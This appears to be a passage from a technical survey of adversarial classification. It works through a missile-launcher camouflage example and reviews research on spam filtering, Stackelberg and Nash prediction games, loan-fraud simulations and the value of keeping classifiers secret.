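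The adapted filter beat an ordinary naive Bayes filter in every round. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's utility alternated between two levels because the spammer kept changing its words. The spammer first added the words that most strongly suggested a legitimate message. After retraining, those words no longer did so, and the spammer dropped them. Once they were gone from spam, they came to suggest a legitimate message again, and the spammer went back to them. The fielder who alternated between Models A and B faced the same cycle with netting and blankets.

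Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such a cycle can continue forever even though an equilibrium exists. Their classifier adds up weighted features, and the adversary can shift each feature by up to a fixed amount. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for targets and −0.3 for harmless objects, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the classifier treats high values as a sign of a target, the adversary moves the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. The retrained classifier then treats low values as the sign, so the adversary pushes the other way and the averages become +0.8 and −0.8. The next classifier returns to the first rule. At equilibrium the classifier gives such a feature no weight, but retraining against the latest attack never reaches that equilibrium if enough features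 are this easy to move.

Keeping the old attacks in the training data may help. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared a malware detector retrained once with one retrained repeatedly on every attack so far. After a single round, up to 90% of the altered malware still got past, depending on the malware family. Repeated retraining cut this to between 0 and 1.89%, and the results settled within three to five rounds. The samples were small, and the attacks all came from one program with a limited set of alterations. The detector could also learn to recognise old and new attacks together. A fielder with only Models A and B can't do that, however many photographs it keeps, because neither model copes with both netting and blankets.

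### What if the enemy plays badly?

Dalvi and colleagues doubted the value of equilibrium strategies because these rest on the assumption that the opponent plays optimally, which they called "highly unrealistic" in their setting. They noted that standard game theory gives no guidance when this assumption fails. They also thought it unlikely that each side would know the other's costs and payoffs, though each could probably make a rough guess.

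Their own adapted classifier has a similar problem, because it assumes that the enemy always finds the cheapest disguise. Suppose evasion is worth 10 to the enemy in the case with the three changes. The fielder then expects a blanket and brushed-out tracks. An enemy who uses netting and brushing instead spends 6 rather than 4, but the fielder may have given no extra probability to the resulting appearance. Taken literally, the formula even lets through an undisguised launcher, because a competent enemy would have disguised it and the recalculated probability that a launcher looks like that is therefore zero.

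Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, replaced the single predicted response with a range of responses, each with a probability, to reflect the fielder's uncertainty about what the enemy values and believes. They tested the method on 4,601 emails, with a spammer who could add one word to each spam message. The method's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. When the spammer's beliefs differed widely from those the fielder expected, it was more accurate than a version that treated the expected beliefs as certain. But allowing for a lot of uncertainty made the results worse when the fielder's expectations were nearly right.

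### Judging a classifier by its equilibrium performance

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, wanted to know where the game would end rather than how to keep the classifier a move ahead. Knowing this would let a fielder tell, before paying for a classifier or a new sensor, whether it would still work once the enemy had adapted.

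In their game the enemy moves first. It picks a transformation T, which changes the whole distribution of malicious objects. The fielder sees the result and retunes its classifier to minimise the cost of its errors. It can't switch to another type of classifier, because developing a new one costs far more than adjusting an old one. The enemy anticipates the retuning and chooses the T that maximises

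gain(T) = E[ profit(T, x) if the retuned classifier passes x, and 0 otherwise ],

where x is a transformed malicious object. The more the enemy has altered an object, the less profit it brings. Both sides know each other's payoffs.

This order favours a fielder who can retune quickly, just as moving second cut the launcher fielder's misses from 40% to 15%. If retraining takes six months, as in Schuyler Moore's example of tyres on aircraft, a game in which the fielder moves first fits better. Kantarcioglu and Xi note in *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later survey of their work, that other researchers adopted that order.

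No formula gives the equilibrium, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues search for it by simulation. For each candidate transformation, they generate altered objects, retrain the classifier on them and average the enemy's profit from those that get past it. They choose which transformation to try next by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones. This takes too long with many features, so they use a shortcut, finding the enemy's best change to each feature separately. In one test the shortcut gave an equilibrium error of 12.3%, close to the true 12.6%, but in another it gave 3.4% when the true error was 5.6%.

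A small example shows why initial accuracy is a poor guide. The fielder can measure one of three features, each of which follows a bell curve in both classes, and the classes are equally common. The enemy can multiply a feature by any number, but larger changes carry larger penalties. The overlap between the two classes' curves determines the starting error rates below.

| Feature | Penalty per unit of change | Error before the enemy adapts | Error at equilibrium |
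|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| Third | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature separates the classes best at first and worst at equilibrium, because the enemy can change it without penalty. The first feature carries the largest penalty for changing it, and its error rate hardly moves, but it was never very informative. The second feature is the best choice, although it has neither the highest starting accuracy nor the largest penalty.

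The same thing happened when they used the shortcut to compare combinations of five simulated features. One pair started with an error rate of 2.3% and ended at 29.7%. Another started at 7.7% and ended at 12.5%, the lowest final rate of any pair.

Sometimes several transformations give the enemy the same gain but cause the fielder different losses, so Kantarcioglu and Xi recommend repeating the search and looking at the fielder's best and worst results. They judge a classifier by the fielder's payoff rather than by how much the enemy has to change its objects, since a heavily altered attack may do no harm.

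### The lending data

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues applied the method to 5,850 loan applications retrieved in February 2010 from the website of LendingClub, an online lender. The enemy is an applicant who misstates facts to get a loan. A naive Bayes classifier sorted good loans from bad ones using 15 features, such as income, credit score and home ownership. LendingClub never checked some of these features, including home ownership. Accuracy below means the share of all applications that the classifier sorted correctly, so misses and false alarms both lower it.

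Before applicants adapted, the classifier's accuracy was 89.95%. When they could change every feature for free, it fell to a little over 61%. With a $500 penalty for each step by which they improved any of five features, including credit score, accuracy was 72.28%. Penalties of $300, $400 and $600 gave similar results. Using only the half of the features that held up best individually, the classifier still reached 70.92%.

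They concluded that the lender didn't need to prepare for the worst case, which might have meant raising interest rates for everyone and losing good borrowers. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give another reason to distrust a worst case that ignores what the enemy needs. They got a fraudulent email past a filter by rewording it slightly. A string of random letters got past even more easily, so a simulated enemy with no restrictions would choose it, even though such a message wouldn't defraud anyone.

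The 72% figure comes from a simulated game in which no real applicant took part. The team assumed that each undetected bad application gained the average loan requested, about $8,979, and also assumed the $500 charge. To get enough bad loans, the team made some by taking applications that the site had listed as removed, cutting the stated income to a third, tripling the debt ratio and lowering the credit score. Those changes made the two classes easier to tell apart, so the 89.95% probably overstates how well the original classifier performed and exaggerates the fall that followed.

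## How does the fielder choose a model the enemy will see?

A fielder that retrains slowly needs a model that will still work once the enemy has studied it. So far the launcher fielder has chosen between two finished models. A developer has far more choice, because training a model means setting its weights, the numbers that determine how much each measurement counts towards the score. This section therefore changes the launcher example so that both sides choose amounts instead of picking from a list. The fielder builds a single model and decides how heavily to weigh shape and heat, and the enemy can use any amount of netting and blanket together.

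Brückner and Scheffer introduced the Stackelberg prediction game in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) to find the best weights for a model the enemy will see. The fielder moves first and picks the weights with the enemy's response in mind. Their example was spam filtering.

### Two costs and two levels

The model gives an object x the score w·x, which is each measurement multiplied by its weight and added up. It labels the object a target if the score is above zero. The fielder has n past examples x₁, …, xₙ with known classes yᵢ (+1 for a target, −1 for a harmless object), and the enemy turns each xᵢ into xᵢ′. In slightly simplified notation, the two sides minimise

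- fielder's cost = Σ aᵢ L(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²
- enemy's cost = Σ bᵢ G(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

L is the fielder's loss on one object, and G is the enemy's loss from that object's score. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ allow some objects to matter more than others, and each set adds up to 1. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Ordinary training often includes it too, because a model with large weights tends to fit the quirks of its training sample. The last term is the enemy's penalty for disguising an object, the squared distance between the original object and the altered one, multiplied by a penalty parameter ρ. Squared distance makes the mathematics easy, but nobody derived it from what disguise requires of spammers or armies.

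The two costs needn't be opposites. A spammer wants its messages delivered, which isn't the same as wanting the email provider to do as badly as possible.

Ideally both sides would average over future objects, but the fielder has none yet. Brückner and Scheffer instead use past examples, altered as the enemy would alter them. The fielder trains on these altered examples, which are a forecast of the objects the model will face later.

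The fielder's problem has two levels:

choose w to minimise the fielder's cost at x′(w), where x′(w) minimises the enemy's cost for that w.

If several responses suit the enemy equally well, Brückner and Scheffer assume the one that hurts the fielder most.

### How far the enemy moves

The problem reduces to a single level under three conditions. The penalty for disguise must be the squared distance above. The enemy's loss G must be convex (its slope never decreases as the score rises) and have no corners. Every combination of feature values must correspond to some object that the enemy could produce. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Brückner and Scheffer's email experiments recorded each word as present or absent, so most altered points would fall between possible messages. Similarly, the enemy can't make a launcher cooler than its surroundings without special equipment.

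When the conditions hold, the enemy's response follows from a short calculation. At the best response, no small further change to xᵢ′ lowers the enemy's cost, so the derivative is zero:

bᵢ G′(w·xᵢ′) w + (ρ/n)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0,

where G′ is the slope of G as the score changes. Rearranging gives

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢ w, with τᵢ = −(n bᵢ/ρ) G′(w·xᵢ′).

The enemy moves each object along the weight vector and in no other direction. Moving at right angles to w would add to the distance without changing the score, so the enemy would pay for nothing. The score changes by τᵢ‖w‖². Because the response is unique, the question of ties disappears, and the fielder can substitute it into its own cost:

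minimise Σ aᵢ L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over w and all the τᵢ, subject to the equation for τᵢ.

The simplest enemy's loss is the score itself, so G(z) = z and the slope is always 1. If all objects matter equally (bᵢ = 1/n) and ρ = 10, then τ = −0.1 for every object. If the fielder has put a weight of 2 on shape and 1 on heat, then w = (2, 1) and ‖w‖² = 4 + 1 = 5, so every score falls by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

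For example, a launcher with a shape reading of 0.1 and a heat reading of 0.1 has a score of 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the model recognises it. The enemy lowers the shape reading by 0.2 and the heat reading by only 0.1, because shape has twice the weight. The new score is 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0 = −0.2, and the launcher evades the model. The enemy has lowered the score by 0.5 with an effort of (10/2) × (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.25. Lowering either reading further would increase the effort by more than it reduced the score.

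The drop in score is ‖w‖²/ρ, which explains why the game penalises large weights. Suppose the fielder doubles both weights. Without an enemy, this changes no decision, since every score doubles and keeps its sign. With an enemy, the launcher's score starts at 0.6 but falls by 2, to −1.4. If the fielder halves the weights instead, the score starts at 0.15 and falls by only 0.125, to 0.025, so the model still recognises the launcher.

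Spreading the weight over more measurements also helps. A model with weights (3, 0), which uses only shape, gives the same launcher the same starting score of 0.3. But its squared weights add up to 9, so the enemy can lower the score to −0.6. With weights (1.5, 1.5), the score ends at −0.15. The fielder can't shrink the weights indefinitely, because all scores would approach zero, and the usual loss functions penalize scores close to zero even when they have the correct sign.

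Oddly, this enemy lowers every score by 0.5, even that of a launcher at 2, which the model will still recognise. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer left messages alone if the filter would catch them anyway. With these weights, bringing a score of z down to zero carries a penalty of z², so an enemy like that spammer, who values each evasion at 1 and nothing else, would hide every launcher scoring up to 1 and leave the rest in the open. This enemy's loss jumps at zero, so it is neither convex nor smooth, and the reduction to one level doesn't apply. The same is true of the original launcher enemy, who cares only about the share of launchers missed. Brückner and Scheffer's game replaces that goal with a smooth one that can be optimised.

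### Linear, logistic and worst-case enemies

Brückner and Scheffer worked out the game for the linear enemy just described and two others. The logistic enemy has the loss G(z) = log(1 + e^z), which rises almost linearly when the score z is high and flattens out near zero when it is low. The worst-case enemy's loss is the negative of the fielder's, so the game is zero-sum except for the enemy's penalty for disguise.

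The table shows what each would do to four objects, with w = (2, 1), ρ = 10 and equal importance as before. For the worst case, the fielder's loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), which Brückner and Scheffer used for the fielder in their experiments.

| Object and original score | After linear enemy | After logistic enemy | After worst-case enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.98 |
| Launcher, 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
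| Lorry, −0.3 | −0.80 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Lorry, −3.0 | −3.50 | −3.02 | −2.98 |

The logistic enemy barely changes the second lorry, because its loss at a score of −3 is already close to zero. The worst-case enemy raises the scores of lorries, because it gains as much from a false alarm as from a miss. It also barely changes the launcher scored 3.0, where a small change has little effect on the fielder's loss. Only the linear enemy gets the launcher scored 0.3 past the model, but this is partly because its loss is twice as steep around zero as the logistic enemy's.

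The linear version is the easiest to solve, because the fielder knows every shift as soon as it has chosen the weights. If the fielder uses the hinge loss, this version becomes an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. A support vector machine looks for a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes, and is normally trained so that targets score at least 1 and harmless objects at most −1. With the numbers above, the game requires targets to score at least 1.5 and harmless objects at most −0.5, because the scores will later fall by 0.5. As disguise becomes harder, the method approaches the ordinary support vector machine.

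In the logistic version, the shift depends on the score that results from it, so each object adds an equation to solve. Standard software can solve these equations, but the combined problem isn't convex, so the software may stop at weights that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. The worst-case version doesn't meet the conditions, because the fielder's loss and its negative can't both be convex unless the loss is a straight line. Brückner and Scheffer instead limit how far each object may move, find the most damaging alteration, adjust the weights and repeat.

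In all three, the fielder minimises a smooth loss plus a penalty on the weights. To get the equilibrium error rate, which the software doesn't return, the fielder would have to shift every test object by its τᵢ and count how many end up on the wrong side of zero.

### The email experiment

Brückner and Scheffer tried the three versions on four collections of email, which they sorted by date.

| Collection | Messages | Period |
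|---|---|---|
| An email provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with added spam | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| Private mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test set | 75,496 | about three months of 2007 |

From the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate ones and trained every method on them. They did this 20 times. They tested the methods on all the later mail, divided into 20 consecutive batches, and scored them by F-measure, an average of the share of flagged mail that was really spam and the share of spam that the filter flagged. Both misses and false alarms lower the F-measure, so the results don't give a miss rate.

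For each batch, they checked whether one method beat another by a statistically significant margin at the 5% level. Four collections of 20 batches each give 80 comparisons between any two methods. The results for the logistic version follow.

| Opponent | Won | Lost | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 | 18 | 32 |
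| Nash model | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Worst-case version | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Linear version | 23 | 10 | 47 |

The first two competing methods ignore the enemy. The third guards against worst-case changes to the features. In the Nash model, both sides choose at the same time. This approach is safe only if the game has a single equilibrium and the enemy can't see the filter and also plays that equilibrium.

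The win over the worst-case version suggests that assuming a totally hostile opponent hurts performance when the opponent has goals of its own. The evidence that it matters who moves first is much weaker. The logistic version and the Nash model were nearly level, and the Nash model beat both of the methods that ignore the enemy by 72 to 0, a more one-sided record than the logistic version's. The 80 contests are also not fully independent, because the same 20 trained filters faced all 20 batches of a collection, so a filter that happened to suit a collection could win many times.

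On the TREC messages, most methods did about equally well, with a slight advantage for the Nash model and for the linear and logistic versions. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short period the messages cover, during which the mail hardly changed. We would expect this result if the game models help by anticipating change, but it doesn't show whether the change in the other three collections was a response to filters or ordinary drift, such as new products to advertise.

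On the email provider's messages, the linear and logistic versions had their largest lead with few training messages, and it shrank as the number rose towards 3,200. Both versions took considerably longer to train than the ordinary methods, although the linear version was the fastest of the game models.

In a further run by Brückner and Scheffer, the simulated logistic sender with ρ = 4 added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. With ρ = 1,024, it changed fewer than two words per spam message and did not change legitimate mail. Although the game treats all senders as one player and penalizes changes to either kind of mail equally, it predicts that legitimate senders will hardly change their writing, because their messages already score low.

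Spammers wrote the later mail in this experiment between 1999 and 2010 to get past the filters of the time. They never saw the filters that Brückner and Scheffer trained, so the mail was not a best response to any of them. The team also did not compare the error that the game predicted at equilibrium with the error that the filters went on to make. They set the cost parameter ρ by cross-validation, training on part of the old mail and keeping the value that worked best on the rest, so ρ was not an estimate of any real quantity. The experiment therefore supports using the game to train a filter that stays accurate as spam changes, but it doesn't test whether the game can predict how many launchers a model will miss once the enemy has adapted.

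### Why two-level problems are hard

The fielder has to solve the enemy's whole problem to judge each set of weights, and the enemy's answer may change completely from one set to the next. This difficulty arose even for the fielder who minded the false alarms from stray blankets and had only one probability to choose. Its loss dropped suddenly when the enemy switched to netting, and a search that follows the slope of the loss can't detect such a drop in advance. The fielder can try every value of a single probability, but trying every combination of thousands of weights is infeasible.

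Brückner and Scheffer point out that two-level problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. This means that no known method solves all of them in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The usual approach replaces the enemy's problem with the equations its solution must satisfy. Brückner and Scheffer note that such methods work only on small problems and don't always reach even a local optimum.

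A later approach is more general but doesn't guarantee the best answer. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) simulates the enemy improving its attack in small steps, calculates how the final attack would change if the fielder altered its weights slightly, and uses the result to adjust the weights. One version stores every step of the simulated attack, which takes a lot of memory but little extra time as the number of choices open to the fielder grows. The other stores only the current step and gets slower as the problem grows. Both require the enemy to have a single best response to each model, which rules out sudden switches between equally good tactics.

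Unlike the email experiment, their test included a computed attack on the test data. A model predicted the quality scores of 4,898 white wines from 11 measurements, and a rival winemaker altered the measurements to push every score towards zero. As the rival cared more about the scores relative to the cost of tampering, an ordinary model's errors grew, while those of the model trained on the game stayed almost constant. But that model was trained with the rival's exact costs, and the attack came from the same formula used in its training. The result therefore confirms that the algorithm solves the game it is given. The algorithm took an average of 131.6 seconds to set 11 weights.

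### Exact solutions for squared losses

One family of these games does have a fast and exact solution. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, studied a fielder who predicts a number and a data provider who wants a particular prediction, such as a lower insurance premium. Both sides use squared losses. If yᵢ is the true value and zᵢ the value that the provider wants, the provider chooses xᵢ′ to minimise

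(w·xᵢ′ − zᵢ)² + γ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²,

and the fielder minimises the sum of (w·xᵢ′ − yᵢ)². Here γ is the price of altering the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, set out the provider's best response as a formula. The prediction after the attack is

w·xᵢ′ = (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the provider wants. Larger weights move it closer to what the provider wants, just as they increased the fall in score in the linear game. With w = (2, 1) and γ = 10, α is 0.5. A launcher with an honest score of 0.3, whose owner wants a score of −1, gets a score of (0.3 − 0.5)/1.5, or about −0.13.

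Substituting this formula into the fielder's cost reduces the problem to one level, but it also introduces a fraction, and the problem still isn't convex. Bishop and colleagues showed that it can nevertheless be solved globally, which means finding the best of all possible sets of weights. They repeatedly halved the range that could contain the lowest achievable cost. Each halving required solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem over matrices that software solves reliably but slowly, and a typical run needed about 30 of them.

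Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that solving one such program is enough, and then reduced it to a much simpler kind. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the halving method took 7,496 seconds (a little over two hours), the single program took 178 seconds, and the simpler version took 0.371 seconds. The team reports a speedup of more than 20,000-fold, but this excludes the 0.405 seconds needed to decompose a large matrix beforehand. Including that step, the speedup is a little under 10,000-fold.

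For larger problems the preparatory step became the bottleneck. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it by a change of variables. They replaced w and α with

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The squares of these new unknowns always add up to 1, so the unknowns form a point on a sphere. In the new variables the fraction disappears, leaving an ordinary least-squares problem whose only constraint is that the solution lie on the sphere. Methods for such problems have existed for decades. The team tested two of them. The faster one can find the global optimum, while the other, a Newton-type method, is not guaranteed to find it.

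In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve the same sphere problem with a different method, which alternates between an unrestricted least-squares step and a step that moves the result back to the sphere. Most of the computation goes into factorising one matrix, which the program does once before reusing the result. They prove that the method reaches the global optimum if a tuning parameter is large enough, though too large a value slows it down.

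The table gives run times on artificial data from the two later papers, with the 2021 method for comparison. "Filled" is the share of data entries that aren't zero.

| Method | Examples × features | Filled | 2021 method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 2022 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | 991 s | 0.037 s |
| Sphere, 2022 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 1% | 1,539 s | 2.4 s |
| Sphere, 2022 | 90,000 × 30,000 | 1% | 1,949 s | 21.7 s |
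| Alternating, 2026 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | 342 s | 0.684 s |

It is unclear whether the 2026 method is faster than the 2022 one. Wei and colleagues ran both at the size in the last row and measured 1.347 seconds for the 2022 method, about twice the time of their own. But Wang and colleagues had reported 0.037 seconds for the 2022 method at the same size and density, on an older computer. The difference may come from how each group ran the software. In the 2026 tests with three times as many examples as features, the newer method was faster up to 20,000 features, but the older one was faster at 25,000 and 30,000. At 30,000, the older method took 2.8 seconds and the newer one took 9.0. Both are fast enough that computing time is no longer an obstacle for this type of game.

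Li and Liu (2024), in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, proved that the sphere method's weights approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. Their proof assumes that the data follow bell curves and that the provider altered them exactly as the game predicts, so it does not cover a provider who behaves differently.

The method handles only a limited type of game, however. The NeurIPS review summary (2020) of Bishop and colleagues' paper called the setting "fairly narrow". In the tests on real data, the model predicts wine scores, house prices, insurance costs and the number of blog comments, which are all numerical values rather than classes. A fielder could use the method for classification by giving targets the value 1 and harmless objects −1, but squared loss is a poor measure of misses. A launcher with a score of 3, which the model recognises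 easily, has a loss of (3 − 1)² = 4, the same as a launcher with a score of −1, which the model misses. The weights that globally minimise this loss may therefore not minimise the number of missed launchers.

The exact methods also cover only linear models, and Wei and colleagues leave other losses and nonlinear models to future work. A fielder could use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features and train a linear model on those. But the assumed effort of disguise would then depend on how far the network's features move, and a piece of netting that is easy to put up might move them a long way.

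## What does the enemy know, and who moves first?

Training a model for an enemy who will study it means preparing for the best-informed opponent. The real enemy may know much less, since banks and email providers don't publish their classifiers and an army has even more reason to keep its own secret. In the launcher example, suppose the fielder has deployed Model B and told nobody. Concealment still has no downside, and the miss rates are unchanged.

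### What is secrecy worth?

The enemy has to guess which model it faces. Let p be the probability it assigns to Model A. The arithmetic is the same as when the fielder drew its model at random, so the enemy prefers netting if p is above 5/13, and Model B then misses 15% of the launchers. If p is below 5/13, the enemy chooses blankets and Model B misses 40%.

But p now describes the enemy's belief about a fixed classifier, rather than the odds of a random draw. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes these two cases. An enemy that knows the odds of a random draw is right on average, while one that is unsure about a fixed classifier may be wrong. For example, if the enemy thinks A and B are equally likely, it picks netting and expects 32.5% of its launchers to escape, but only 15% do.

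In the second row below, the fielder draws its model at random. In the other rows it has fielded B.

| What the enemy knows | What it does | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| That the model is B | Blankets | 40% |
| Only that the fielder draws A with probability 5/13 | Netting or blankets | 28.5% on average |
| Nothing certain, but gives A more than a 5/13 chance | Netting | 15% |
| Nothing certain, but gives A less than a 5/13 chance | Blankets | 40% |
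| Nothing, and picks the one tactic with the best worst case | Netting | 15% |
| Nothing, and nets 6/13 of its launchers at random | Netting and blankets | 28.5% |

The fifth enemy chooses netting because that guarantees that at least 15% of its launchers escape, whichever model is in use, while blankets guarantee only 10%. The last enemy doesn't know the model either, but it secures an escape rate of at least 28.5% by splitting its launchers in the equilibrium proportions. Keeping the model secret lowers the escape rate below 28.5% only if the enemy guesses wrongly or plays too cautiously.

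Keeping Model B secret cuts its miss rate from 40% to 15% if the enemy is misled into using netting, but the fielder loses those 25 points if the secret then gets out. If the fielder can't be sure of its secret, fielding B still misses fewer launchers on average than a random draw when the chance that the enemy chooses netting is above 6/13, or about 46%. Fielding Model A in secret is a bigger gamble, since it misses 10% of launchers under blankets and 50% under netting.

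### Why hiding a model can hurt a bank

Most research on hidden classifiers concerns people who want a loan, a job or a university place and alter their features to get it. Here secrecy sometimes hurts the side that keeps the secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, defined the "price of opacity" as

error when applicants must guess the classifier − error when they know it.

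The bank in their model trains its classifier assuming that applicants will know it, and uses that same classifier in both cases. Applicants who don't know it estimate it from past decisions about other people.

One of their simulations shows how a tiny error in applicants' estimates of a bank's threshold can make the bank reject many people who deserve loans. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above 0 deserves a loan. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 2. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 2, so that exactly the deserving applicants can reach it. But if they all believe the threshold is 1.99, those who start between 0 and 1.99 raise their scores only to 1.99, and the bank rejects them, nearly 48% of all applicants. In the simulation, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions.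 As they saw more, it levelled off at around 30, even though their estimates had become very accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website, with simulated applicants. Hiding the classifier raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. They prove that hiding it must raise the error rate if the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the classifier is more than twice the bank's error rate with informed applicants. In other cases, hiding it can lower the error rate.

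Secrecy has the opposite effect for a military fielding a launcher classifier, and the paper's proof shows why. Whenever secrecy changes someone's result, it changes an acceptance into a rejection. A bank loses when this happens to a good borrower. For the launcher classifier, acceptance means the label "harmless", so secrecy can only turn some of those labels into "target". If launchers are the only objects that adapt, every such change catches a launcher, and hiding a given model can't increase misses. The bank's problem would return if harmless people also adapted, for instance if aid convoys marked their lorries hoping the classifier would pass them.

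Hiding Model B also leaves the fielder unsure how the enemy will respond, a problem Ghalme and colleagues describe as the firm keeping itself in the dark. The fielder would know to expect blankets if it published the model. With the model hidden, it doesn't know whether to expect 15% or 40%, so it can safely promise only 40%.

### Telling the enemy part of the truth

A fielder can also reveal partial information about its classifier. In Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues' *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the learner announces a set of classifiers that includes the real one, and people respond according to their beliefs about which it is. In one example, an unqualified applicant loses 0.75 in utility by imitating a qualified one and gains 1 by passing. An applicant who knows the rule will imitate and pass. An applicant who thinks imitation has only an even chance of working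 expects to gain 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 lost, and so doesn't try. Doubt has less effect on an enemy that loses nothing by hiding its launchers. It may change how the enemy disguises a launcher, but it won't make the enemy leave one in the open.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people are more cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the announced set. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a standard classifier trained for informed users was 88.4% accurate. Adding one decoy classifier to the announcement raised accuracy to 94.5%, and adding two raised it to 99.2%. Complete secrecy was worse than two decoys, because some qualified people have to change their features before a simple classifier will accept them. That reason for stopping short of full secrecy again doesn't apply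 if only launchers adapt.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found a drawback that could affect an army too. Their decision-maker learns from a stream of people, one at a time, and updates the classifier as it goes. People who know the current classifier don't bother to change their features when no change would help, so the decision-maker sees what they really look like. People who are guessing may change anyway, and the decision-maker then can't tell which of many originals it is looking at. In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by up to roughly

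k/(1 − γ),

where k is the largest number of different originals that can end up looking the same, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember past classifiers. These are bounds for learners that don't randomise, and they assume that some available classifier would make no mistakes at all once people had responded to it. Neither A nor B comes close to that. Still, an enemy who disguises every launcher on a guess does leave the fielder with fewer clean pictures to train on.

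### Learning the model by testing it

An enemy that doesn't know how a classifier works can learn by testing it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker instead starts with one object that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they pass. It only has to find a passing object whose disguise takes little more effort than the easiest possible one, which it can do without reconstructing the classifier. For classifiers that add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek prove that a manageable number of queries is enough under simple assumptions about that effort.

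How far this applies to launchers depends on what counts as a query. A spammer can open a free email account and send it test messages all day. An enemy with a captured drone could test netting and blankets against it almost as easily. An enemy without one may have to put a launcher in view and see whether anyone attacks it. Even then, the launcher may survive for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

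### If neither side sees the other's choice

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models a game in which the fielder sets its weights and the enemy alters its data at the same time. Each side has its own cost function, as in the Stackelberg game. This is the Nash model that nearly tied with the best Stackelberg version in the email experiment.

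At least one Nash equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties for large weights and altered data are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded, convex sets. Brückner and colleagues give further conditions under which there is only one. Brückner and Scheffer's earlier proof of this result had an error, which Kanzow found before working with them on the new proof.

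The fielder can rely on these weights only if the enemy is rational, the equilibrium is unique and the enemy has no advance information about the model. Each side must also know the other's costs and options. Brückner and colleagues warn that if the two sides play their parts of different equilibria, the costs can be arbitrarily high for both. They recommend the Stackelberg game instead if the enemy can find out about the model before acting.

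The 5/13 draw in the launcher example doesn't need most of this protection, but only because that game is zero-sum. If the enemy has costs or aims of its own, the fielder's equilibrium strategy may work well only against the enemy's equilibrium response.

### The slower side leads

Whether a fielder leads depends on more than what it announces. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that it depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so the filter leads. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, each new campaign soon faces a filter that has adjusted to it. The spammers then do best by choosing emails that will still work after the filter reacts, so they lead.

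They prove that if the gap in speed is large enough, ordinary learning methods bring the two sides to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proof assumes that both sides learn competently and that the losses are suitably smooth.

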